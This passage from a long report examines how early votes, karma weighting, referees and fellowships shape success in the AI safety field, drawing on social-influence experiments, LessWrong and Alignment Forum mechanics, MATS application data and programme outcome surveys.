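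Better songs did better on average. The best ones rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs by number of downloads instead of randomly, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased. Most forums also put high-scoring posts at the top, so the second experiment is the closer comparison.

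Within any one world, people agreed with each other more than they would have if they had chosen independently, so the winning songs would have seemed deserving to anyone who saw only that world. But "quality" here means appeal to similar listeners. A research post can also be right or wrong, and careful readers may be able to tell which, regardless of its score.

### One random vote

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a social news site an up-vote, a down-vote or neither, then tracked the comments' scores. The single up-vote raised final scores by 25 percent on average, according to Taylor's own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). This is herding, in which people follow others' visible choices instead of judging independently.

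The down-vote had no clear long-term effect. Some people added down-votes, but others gave up-votes to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out.

Muchnik and colleagues observed the same users many times, so they could also check whether an up-vote raised scores by attracting more people who like to vote up. They found little sign of this. Groups of users did give a higher proportion of up-votes to comments that already had one, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The site listed comments by time, so an extra vote didn't move a comment up the page.

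Reddit, a much larger site, does rank by score. Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment there with 93,019 posts and more than 96,000 comments, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

| Random vote | Effect on a post's final score | Effect on a comment's final score |
|---|---|---|
| One up-vote | +11% | No clear effect |
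| One down-vote | −5% | −37% |

The up-vote also made a post about 25 percent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. However, a few posts and comments get enormous scores, which makes averages unstable. Up-votes helped comments according to one statistical test, but Glenski and Weninger warned that the test was unreliable for data this lopsided.

On Reddit, people didn't correct unfair down-votes, perhaps because fewer of them had the chance. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments on a post by default, so an early down-vote on a busy page can hide a comment from people who would have disagreed with the vote. Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who showed people the same stories in different orders. Ranking by popularity picked winners inconsistently. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of dull material.

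Voters may not notice when earlier votes influence them. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

### Random support on four platforms

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published experiments on four websites. They gave early support to randomly chosen fundraising projects on Kickstarter, product reviews on Epinions and petitions on Change.org, then counted the further support from other people. The sociologist Kieran Healy described the experiments in detail in *success breeds success up to a point* (2014).

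| Platform | Random early support | Average further support without it | Average further support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The researchers gave an award to some of the most productive 1 percent of Wikipedia editors. A month later, those editors had received more awards from other editors than equally productive ones who had not been given it. Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing reputation, because the award went to a person and not to one piece of work.

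The researchers had judged all the Epinions reviews very helpful before rating any of them. The result therefore shows that early support can raise some good reviews above others, but it doesn't show that early support can rescue bad ones.

They also varied the amount of support on Kickstarter. Without help, 32 percent of projects attracted at least one later donor, compared with 74 percent after one random donation and 87 percent after four. The first donation added 42 percentage points. The next three together added only 13, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. Some slowing was inevitable because the share can't exceed 100 percent, but the researchers concluded that cumulative advantage alone might not be enough to produce extreme inequality between people of similar merit.

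In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated that experiment with 400 new petitions on economic inequality because the first petition result was uncertain. Each petition received 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. Excluding people who signed several petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The researchers estimated that it took about 150 early signatures to bring in one more. When they included the repeat signers, the effect was no longer significant.

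That is a tiny effect, but the study had no petitions with zero signatures, so it would have missed any large jump from none to a few. Van de Rijt and colleagues also added too few signatures to put a petition on the site's "Popular" list, so the extra signatures could persuade people who saw a petition but couldn't make the site show it to more people, as an early vote often does on a forum.

### When following the crowd is rational

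The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in 1992 that sensible people can all end up ignoring what they know and following others, even if none of them is lazy or wants to fit in. This is called an information cascade.

Suppose a new post is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reader forms an impression of it that is right 70 percent of the time, sees all the earlier votes, and then votes for whichever conclusion is more likely. If the evidence is tied, readers go with their own impression.

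The first reader likes the post and votes it up. The second also likes it and does the same. The third reader, Carla, dislikes it. She can infer that the first two readers both liked it, since the second would have voted it down otherwise. Each favourable impression multiplies the odds that the post is good by 7/3, and her own unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7:

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

Even after Carla takes her own doubts into account, there is a 70 percent chance that the post is good, so she votes it up. The fourth reader knows that Carla would have voted this way whatever she thought of the post, and so learns nothing from her vote. That leaves the fourth reader, and everyone after, in the same position Carla was in. The post could collect a hundred up-votes that reflect only the first two readers' opinions.

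If the post is bad, the chance that the first two readers both like it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and the chance that they both dislike it is 49 percent. Otherwise they disagree, their votes cancel out, and the next two readers start again. Overall, about 16 percent of bad posts end up with a run of up-votes. If 101 readers had voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

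Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. If Carla were an expert whose impressions were right 90 percent of the time, her dislike would lower the chance that the post is good to 38 percent, and she would vote it down. Written comments also help, since a reader who explains an objection gives later readers more information than a vote does.

Real forums differ from this model because people can abstain, and many vote for what they enjoyed instead of trying to work out the truth. Salganik and colleagues said their music results resembled information cascades but were not identical to them.

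### How LessWrong counts votes

LessWrong calls a post's score its karma. A user's own karma is the total from all their posts and comments, and it determines how much their votes count. Anyone with an account can cast an ordinary vote with a click or a strong vote by holding the button down. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, gives these values:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
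|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Weighting votes by karma is cumulative advantage in the strict sense, since people whose posts did well gain more say over which posts do well next. It also gives established authors a small head start, because the site automatically counts an author's own up-vote on a new comment. A comment by someone with 1,000 karma starts with 2 points, while a newcomer's starts with 1.

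The front page ranks recent posts by karma, with a penalty that grows with age. In a simplified version, posts are ranked by karma divided by (hours since posting + 2)^1.5. Suppose Ana and Ben, both new, publish equally good posts at the same moment, each starting with 1 point. A user with 10,000 karma happens to see Ana's first and gives it a strong vote, while another newcomer gives Ben's an ordinary one. Ana's post now has 10 points and Ben's has 2. With no further votes, Ana's would rank as high after almost seven hours as Ben's did after one. In that time, many more people would see Ana's post than Ben's, and some of them would vote for it.

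The age penalty limits how long such a lead can last, because even a popular post eventually drops below newer ones. But it also makes the first few hours more important, since a good post that gets its votes two days late may never appear near the top.

Giving more weight to experienced users could make early scores more accurate, but only if those users are much better judges. If nine newcomers vote independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. One user whose strong vote is worth 9 points would need to be right 90 percent of the time to do as well.

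Members of these communities have raised similar concerns. *Meta*, a LessWrong post, discusses the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues as a warning about the site's own karma, although its author thought members generally used karma well. *revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has a similar system, argues that weighted votes let fairly few people decide what everyone sees, and so encourage groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen main posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points. Both posts make reasonable arguments about the rules, but neither measures how much early votes change final scores.

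Early down-votes can also have lasting effects. LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily down-voted users can post or comment, and it warns newcomers that this may happen if they start posting before they have learnt the site's norms. The limits help keep out bad material, but they also give someone who had an unlucky start fewer chances to recover.

### Second looks at a post

Some LessWrong features let people reassess a post rather than rely only on its early score. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they agree and whether they want to see more comments like it. Only the second vote adds to the author's karma, so someone with an unpopular but well-argued view can still build a reputation. This helps only if voters judge the two questions separately, and it doesn't hide earlier votes from them.

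Moderators also choose a few posts each week to "curate". Curated posts get a star and are emailed to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically open the email. Curation can draw attention to a good post that few people noticed. But moderators are presumably more likely to read posts that are already popular, and curating those posts adds to their early lead.

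The most direct correction to early votes is LessWrong's Annual Review, which the site describes as a check on whether posts still seem valuable once the initial hype has faded and people have had time to find their flaws. Each winter, members reconsider posts that are between one and two years old. They nominate posts for two weeks, and any post with two preliminary votes goes forward. They then write reviews for four weeks, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. The final round uses quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the last, which encourages members to spread their votes over several posts. The site published the results for posts from 2024 in February 2026.

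Posts need only two votes to go forward, which helps neglected ones. However, members can nominate only what they remember reading, and more of them will have read the posts that did well at first. The Review also creates new advantages for the winners, which the site has experimented with displaying prominently and giving special artwork.

Researchers could use the Review's results to check whether posts with high karma on their first day still do well more than a year later. A close match between early karma and later results wouldn't prove that the early votes were accurate, because they may have determined which posts people read and remembered. A better test would compare similar posts whose early votes differed by something close to chance, such as whether a user with a powerful vote happened to be online.

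### Getting into the Alignment Forum

Votes matter less directly on the Alignment Forum, where people decide who gets in. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, much of which dates from 2021, puts membership at about 50 to 100. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else can submit work for review, which may take a few days, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it.

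The forum advises prospective members to write a lot of good alignment research, post it on LessWrong and join the discussions there. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Membership usually comes only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work, and the administrators look for people whose contributions have repeatedly earned promotion.

The Alignment Forum's system of promotion and membership both amplifies and corrects early luck. If a member promotes Ben's first post, Ben can reply to comments on it there, where more established researchers will see what he writes. That makes a second promotion more likely. But one lucky post shouldn't be enough to make him a member, because that decision depends on a longer record and on more than one person's opinion.

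The two sites also keep separate scores, as the forum's *welcome and faq* explains. Alignment Forum readers see only the karma that comes from that forum, so votes from LessWrong's wider audience don't count toward the score they see. A high LessWrong score may still have an indirect effect by leading Alignment Forum members to the post.

### From a popular post to a job

Even a precise estimate of how votes affect posts wouldn't show how they affect careers, where the effect could be much smaller. Suppose an early vote raises the chance that Ben's post finds a wide audience from 20 to 25 percent, and a wide audience raises his chance of a job offer that year from 5 to 10 percent. The early vote then raises his chance of an offer from 6 to 6.25 percent.

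Posts could still help people enter the field. They give employers something to read, and BlueDot Impact counts recent writing as evidence when it considers people for grants. Regular discussion on a forum can also make researchers feel they know someone they haven't met, which matters in a field this insular. But the employers MATS interviewed valued direct collaboration more than publications, so a high score probably helps most by starting conversations that lead to collaboration.

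The value of a forum reputation also depends on who is judging it. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established academics have a low opinion of LessWrong and think its users are overconfident. A reputation there might therefore help Ben at a safety organisation but do little for him at a university. He would not escape early votes by publishing elsewhere, either. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people at machine learning conferences have usually seen the big papers on Twitter already, and that researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their influence depends mostly on likes.

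To measure the effect on careers, researchers would need to follow people who wrote similar posts but had better or worse luck with early votes, including those who then stopped writing. If newcomers react to a poor score as academics do to narrowly missing a grant, an unlucky first hour could keep Ben from writing his next posts.

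## What do one fellowship's application records say about connections and ability?

In one application round at MATS, mentors chose applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation much more often than other applicants. The number of earlier AI safety activities on an application barely predicted whom they chose. In the previous cohort, mentors had rated fellows with such referees slightly higher than other fellows, which is weak evidence against plain favouritism. But the records can't show how much applicants benefited from the connections themselves and how much from the ability that may have won them those connections.

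The data come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 and published on a website separate from the programme's main one. Whoever wrote it had access to applications from five cohorts and wanted to improve selection for autumn 2026. Its technical notes mention a file of instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a language model probably did some of the work. AI models also produced some of the data, such as the labels for referees. Many of the samples contain fewer than 100 people.

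The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, so the tables are a safer guide. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* states that applicants with the lowest scores in the last stage "essentially never get ranked", and recommends automatically rejecting the bottom 30 to 40 percent. But in its table, mentors ranked 19 percent of the lowest tenth and 30 percent of the third-lowest tenth. Rejecting the bottom 30 percent would have removed 32 of the table's 130 ranked applicants.

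### How MATS chose among 2,203 applicants

The records mainly cover the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, the first for which MATS reviewed all applications centrally before passing them to mentors. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model graded their materials. For the Empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Those who got through then applied to particular streams, each run by one mentor or a small group, who ranked the applicants they wanted.

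MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The count for the third stage is uncertain because MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* includes 1,059 people who applied to streams.

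"Ranked" means that at least one stream put the person on its list. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses this as its main measure of success because the number of offers depends on the number of places. The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Much like Ben, they had a mentor who wanted them but no place yet.

Mentors' rankings matched the central score only loosely. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The correlation between a stream's ranking and the central score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, and was negative in seven streams. Most of the lists were so short that chance could explain many of these differences. Still, Ben might do better than Ana with a different mentor.

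### Applicants with a referee in the field

Applicants could name up to two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 250 applicants named at least one referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 49 of them, or 19.6 percent, compared with 7.2 percent of all other applicants.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage. The records list no referee for 412 people, often because MATS rejected them before they completed a full application, and mentors ranked only three of them. The table's last column excludes these 412 people.

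| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with one | Ranked, all others | Ranked, others who named a referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| University, in AI | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

In this fairer comparison, a referee from a university AI department or the AI industry makes little difference, but people with a referee at an AI safety organisation still have more than twice the success rate of others. This fits MATS's interviews with employers, who said they rely on recommendations from people whose standards they know. But 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so having one is not a requirement.

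There are several possible reasons for the advantage. The label records only where a referee works, but mentors could also read what the referee had written. MATS contacts referees directly with its own questions, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, so some mentors may have responded to a detailed and favourable report. Applicants with these referees have also usually worked with somebody in the field, so they may have more relevant research to show, and they may have got that earlier work because they were good at it.

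According to the analysis, references add little to what MATS already knows about applicants. But its statistical model for the last stage includes only the types and number of referees, so it can't show whether mentors favoured people with contacts over equally scored applicants without them. A useful test would compare applicants with the same central score, some with a referee at an AI safety organisation and some without.

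MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 14 applicants who were trainees of one mentor and whose central scores were too low for the last stage. Eight of them still ended up on a stream's list, while none of the 892 other applicants rejected at that point did. The eight probably got in through the mentor's own selection process, which he runs alongside the general one. He may also have known their work much better than an application could show, so their success isn't good evidence of favouritism.

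These trainees can't explain the overall advantage either. Twenty-three of the mentor's trainees applied, and streams ranked 13 of them. Even if all 23 had named someone at an AI safety organisation, leaving them out would only reduce the 19.6 percent to 15.9 percent.

### Earlier involvement in AI safety

If each opportunity simply made the next one more likely, applicants with more AI safety activities should have done better. The application form asked which kinds of involvement people had, including courses, research programmes and work with organisations. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether the number they selected predicted their success.

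It measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher value than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The number of earlier involvements had an AUC of 0.525. In the last stage of the Empirical track it was 0.518, and MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the number of involvements to the central score did not improve predictions.

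MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the central score had an AUC of 0.82 in the Empirical track. That figure is high partly because MATS used the score to decide who could reach the mentors. Among the 791 people in the last stage, the AUC was 0.68.

An AUC can be low even when an advantage is large, if few people have that advantage. About 26 percent of the ranked applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 10 percent of the rest. If we pick one person at random from each group, there is a 23 percent chance that only the ranked one has such a referee, a 7 percent chance that only the other does, and a 70 percent chance that both or neither do. The AUC counts these ties as half, so it is 23 percent plus 35 percent, or 0.58, although people with these referees succeeded almost three times as often as others. The number of involvements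 had an even lower AUC.

But that number may be a poor measure of experience, because a short course counts the same as a long research programme. The margin of error around its AUC is also only about half as wide as for other measures of the same people, which suggests that most applicants had the same count. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives an AUC of 0.572 for what seems to be the same measure in the same group of 791, which is still weak but leaves more room for a real advantage.

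Applicants' years of involvement predicted success somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 who gave a usable answer. People involved for longer may have learnt more or met more potential referees, and those who lost interest would have left before applying.

None of these measures shows whether an earlier fellowship helps someone get into MATS, which is one of the most direct questions about cumulative advantage in AI safety. Christopher Clay's LinkedIn profiles couldn't show this either. The application records are the best available, and the form did ask applicants which programmes and courses they had taken. But a bug swapped the two follow-up questions, so the answers are unreliable for anyone who hadn't selected both options.

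Applicants also put AI risks in order of priority on the form, and MATS scored them by how closely their order matched its reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with that order and 3.8 percent of the fifth who agreed least. The score may partly measure knowledge of AI safety, which a selector has good reason to value. But it also favours people who have picked up the field's usual opinions, and Transformer's interviewees worried about this kind of narrowing.

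### People who applied again

About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before, and they did much better than first-time applicants:

| | Returning | First-time | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, among all applicants | 15.2% | 6.2% | 9.0 points | 2.4 |
| Ranked, in the last stage of the Empirical track | 25.9% | 14.6% | 11.3 points | 1.8 |

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* concludes that the gap between the two groups narrows substantially in the last stage and comes mostly from getting through the earlier stages. The ratio does fall, but the gap in percentage points grows.

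Returning applicants to the Empirical track were 1.6 times as likely as first-time applicants to reach the last stage (about 49 percent compared with 31 percent). Mentors then ranked returning applicants 1.8 times as often. Even in terms of ratios, the mentors' choices contributed at least as much to the advantage as the earlier stages did, so it is doubtful that the earlier stages matter most.

The central score doesn't explain why mentors preferred returning applicants, because the two groups in the last stage had nearly the same average (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4). Returning applicants may have had strengths the score didn't capture, or may have known better which streams suited them. Some may have met mentors since their last attempt.

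Rejection doesn't seem to count heavily against people who apply again, which is good news for Ben, but this isn't evidence that rejection improves anyone. Applicants reported only whether they had applied before, so MATS may have nearly accepted, or even accepted, some of the returning applicants. People with little chance of getting in may also have given up, and this collider bias would make those who returned look better, as in the studies of grant applicants. About 85 percent of returning applicants didn't get onto any stream's list.

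Applying to more streams was also associated with success. Mentors ranked 5.5 percent of people who applied to one or two streams, but 18.7 percent of those who applied to three to five. MATS attributes most of this to stronger candidates applying more widely, but in its statistical model, the number of streams had a larger coefficient than the central score (0.28 against 0.19). The score was designed for the Empirical track and the model also included people from other tracks, so this doesn't prove that extra applications help. Still, a newcomer who applies to only one or two streams may be giving up chances.

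### Did fellows with these referees do better?

If mentors admitted well-connected applicants mainly as a favour to colleagues, those fellows should do worse in the programme than fellows who got in without contacts. Suppose mentors admit strangers who would score at least 7 in the programme, but admit anyone with a friend in the field who would score at least 6. If both groups of applicants include equal numbers of people who would score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the admitted strangers will average 8 and the well-connected fellows 7.5.

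MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* could compare fellows' referees with their performance only for the ninth cohort, the one before summer 2026. Mentors had rated these fellows on their technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31.

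This difference of a third of a point is small. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of the fellows in that cohort scored between 6.75 and 8.25, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce such a gap. If selectors had simply favoured people with these referees, we would expect those people to have been worse fellows, but the result gives no sign of that. Fellows with referees from university AI departments did score lower than others, at 7.18 against 7.67. That could mean selectors trusted academic references too much, though it may also be chance, since MATS compared several types of referee.

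A referee's employer did not help explain mentors' later ratings of fellows beyond the scores reviewers had given them as applicants. Those scores covered research independence, publications, technical skill and motivation to work on AI safety. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, they accounted for 18.3 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding the referee's employer to the analysis did not change that figure. Reviewers may already have noticed whatever a well-placed referee indicates about an applicant. If so, mentors who gave the referee's employer extra weight would be counting the same evidence twice.

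In May, MATS nevertheless recommended showing reviewers more prominently which applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation, because having one predicted ranking. This argument is partly circular, since ranking measures whom mentors choose and a label that predicts it may just reflect their existing preferences. Making the label more prominent could strengthen those preferences without helping mentors find better fellows.

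The comparison of mentors' scores doesn't rule out favouritism either, because an average doesn't show how the weakest person admitted from each group performed. In the example, suppose the applicants with contacts had included four times as many people who would score 9. The fellows with contacts would then average 8.1, slightly more than the strangers, even though mentors had set a lower bar for applicants with contacts.

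The people MATS rejected also have no scores. A stranger who narrowly missed a place might have done better than the well-connected person who took it. The people giving the scores belong to the same network as the referees. They may know a referee personally, or rate a fellow more highly because that fellow already talks about AI safety as they do.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three earlier cohorts, applicants with higher coding test scores were much more likely to get in, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. But among those who became fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, and MATS recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because anyone who got in despite a low score probably had other strengths. This collider bias could also hide the value of a good reference.

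Coding tests can also help people without contacts. In summer 2026, 14 applicants missed MATS's usual bar but reached the last stage because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Mentors ranked five of them, or 36 percent, compared with 19 percent of everyone in the last stage of that track. Five people are too few to show that the exception worked well, but it gave applicants a second chance based on a test rather than on whom they knew.

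### How well applications predict performance

Applications poorly predicted which fellows mentors would rate highly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measured this with R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains. Its models used inputs such as coding scores, education and skills, plus reviewers' scores in the later two cohorts.

Random numbers will match a small group's ratings to some extent, so a model can appear to explain the ratings even when its measures are useless. The models seem to have used five measures for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. The last column shows the average R² that the same number of random measures would produce.

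| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The result for the seventh cohort is no better than chance, and the other two probably overstate how well applications would predict new fellows' performance. The accompanying text puts R² below 0.25 in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three.

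MATS fellows, like the school superintendents in Wisconsin, have already come through demanding selection, so they differ much less than applicants do. Weak prediction among fellows therefore doesn't mean that MATS would do as well choosing at random. But the figures suggest that small differences between good applicants, like the one between Ana and Ben, are weak evidence of how they would perform.

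Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall impression accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation across the four ratings. Mentors who liked a fellow's research also tended to give high marks for knowledge and commitment. Some fellows may be good at everything, but a mentor impressed by one quality may also rate the others more generously.

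Reviewers also grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings was only 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. The grades were also nearly unrelated to whether fellows later published. If the grades and mentors' ratings are so weakly correlated, even an excellent application process could not predict both well.

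Later publications depend less on a mentor's opinion, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* seems to show that applications predict them better. Across four cohorts, the AUC for predicting whether a fellow published ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. But MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes the predictions look better than they are. One cohort's model was based on only 21 people, and its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. Only about one in seven fellows from the ninth cohort had published, probably because they had only had about six months.

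In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the best predictor of an applicant's later publications was the score reviewers gave their earlier ones. This could be because some people are better researchers throughout their careers, or because publishing once makes it easier to publish again, through more experience, better coauthors or a more impressive CV.

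## Do AI safety fellowships cause their alumni's success?

Nobody knows how much AI safety fellowships contribute to their alumni's success, because none of the main programmes seems to have published a comparison with similar applicants it turned down. Most alumni who report back work in the field, and many believe the fellowship helped. But selective programmes pick people who are already likely to succeed, so a fellowship that taught its fellows nothing could still have impressive alumni.

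### What MATS alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 people (46 percent) replied. Of these, 78 percent worked on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. That figure includes the 29 percent of respondents who did so as independent researchers and may not have had a job at an organisation.

A 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni, so some 85 didn't reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those 85 were, to 90 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

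Most MATS alumni made contacts through the program. In a survey of alumni, 63 percent had met a research collaborator there and 54 percent a mentor or adviser, while 15 percent had made none of the kinds of connection the survey listed.

MATS also asked alumni what would have happened without the programme. On publications, most commonly LessWrong posts, 78 percent answered that theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened. These two answers mean quite different things, since someone who sees a one in five chance that they would never have written a paper can honestly choose "possibly". Ten percent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. One respondent wrote that the safety organisation Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A few thought the programme had held them back, including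 one who came away feeling out of place in the field and became less involved.

MATS alumni know their own plans better than anyone, but they can't observe what would have happened if MATS had rejected them. Ana might believe that she owes her career to her fellowship, without knowing that another programme would have accepted her a month later.

About 30 percent of MATS respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, when the programme paid $4,800 a month. This is weak evidence that they didn't need the programme. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, but being willing to work unpaid doesn't give them a mentor or a reference.

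In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni again and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, alumni mentioned greater skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times.

Skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. According to the written summary, however, alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials. That is true only if one adds together the mentions of the résumé, connections and references, which total 75. But this compares three answers with one, and a mentor's reference may describe skills that the fellow learnt at MATS.

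The survey's employment figures are also doubtful. For the most recent group of alumni, the table lists 94 percent as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI). Either the categories overlap almost completely or some of the labels are wrong.

MATS warns that its survey respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, but their publication rate looks fairly typical. About 74 percent of the 53 respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts reported a publication since the programme. Records that MATS compiled separately show one for 113 of the 148 fellows in those cohorts, or 76 percent. The records extend past the survey date, so the respondents may have been somewhat ahead of other fellows when they answered. Even if every fellow had replied, the survey wouldn't show how the rejected applicants had done.

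### How many would have entered the field anyway?

Other programmes publish high success rates. More than 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, and over 65 percent of all its fellows have published work from their fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80 percent of its first cohort work full-time in AI safety. If 70 percent of the applicants Astra narrowly rejected also found safety jobs, the fellowship added perhaps 10 percentage points, but if only 30 percent did, it added 50. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* offers testimonials from twelve fellows, one of whom credits the fellowship with "a big counterfactual impact" on a project. The testimonials show that some people value the programme, but not how many would have succeeded without it.

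Two older reports tried to separate people who changed direction from people who would have entered AI safety anyway. BlueDot looked up all 342 people it had offered a place on its 2022 alignment course. When they were accepted, 18 were working on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 were. But 85 of the 105 new people had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot concluded that most of the other 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course.

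The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. It looks much more cost-effective if that total is divided among the 105 people, at about £1,400 each, than among the 20, at about £7,500 each.

The true number could be higher or lower than 20. Some of the 85 might have failed to enter the field without the course. Some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway, because ChatGPT's release during those two years drew much more attention to AI. BlueDot could also have looked up the about 108 applicants it turned down in the same way, to see how many entered the field without the course. That comparison would have overstated the course's effect, since the rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average.

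AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams work on research projects, paid for an outside assessment. Arb Research, the consultancy that carried it out, estimated in several ways how many participants had become AI safety researchers because of the camp:

| What counted as a new researcher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
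| Same, without people who already had related research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Said in the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The highest estimate is thirteen times the lowest. Arb had no comparison group either, so it settled on 5 to 10 percent by judging which assumptions were sensible. It was also not fully independent, because an Arb co-founder was one of the people who called the camp pivotal.

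### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited the results published by 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, ERA, ARENA, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None of the 17 had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, only one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

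The auditor found this frustrating because the programmes already have most of what they need. They score applicants, reject the large majority and keep their contact details. They could use LinkedIn to find out where applicants ended up.

Several programmes replied. A MATS staff member wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results, and that MATS was preparing an updated analysis. The investigations may be good, but outsiders can't check whether they compared fellows with non-fellows, and applicants and smaller funders can't use them.

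The same person argued against assigning places at random. Mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest applicants, so a weaker fellow could waste the time of a mentor who is hard to replace. The most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. The auditor answered that a study of past applicants would avoid these problems because it would use decisions mentors had already made. That seems right, since a shortage of time is a reason not to disrupt the next cohort but has little bearing on whether to study the 2024 applicants.

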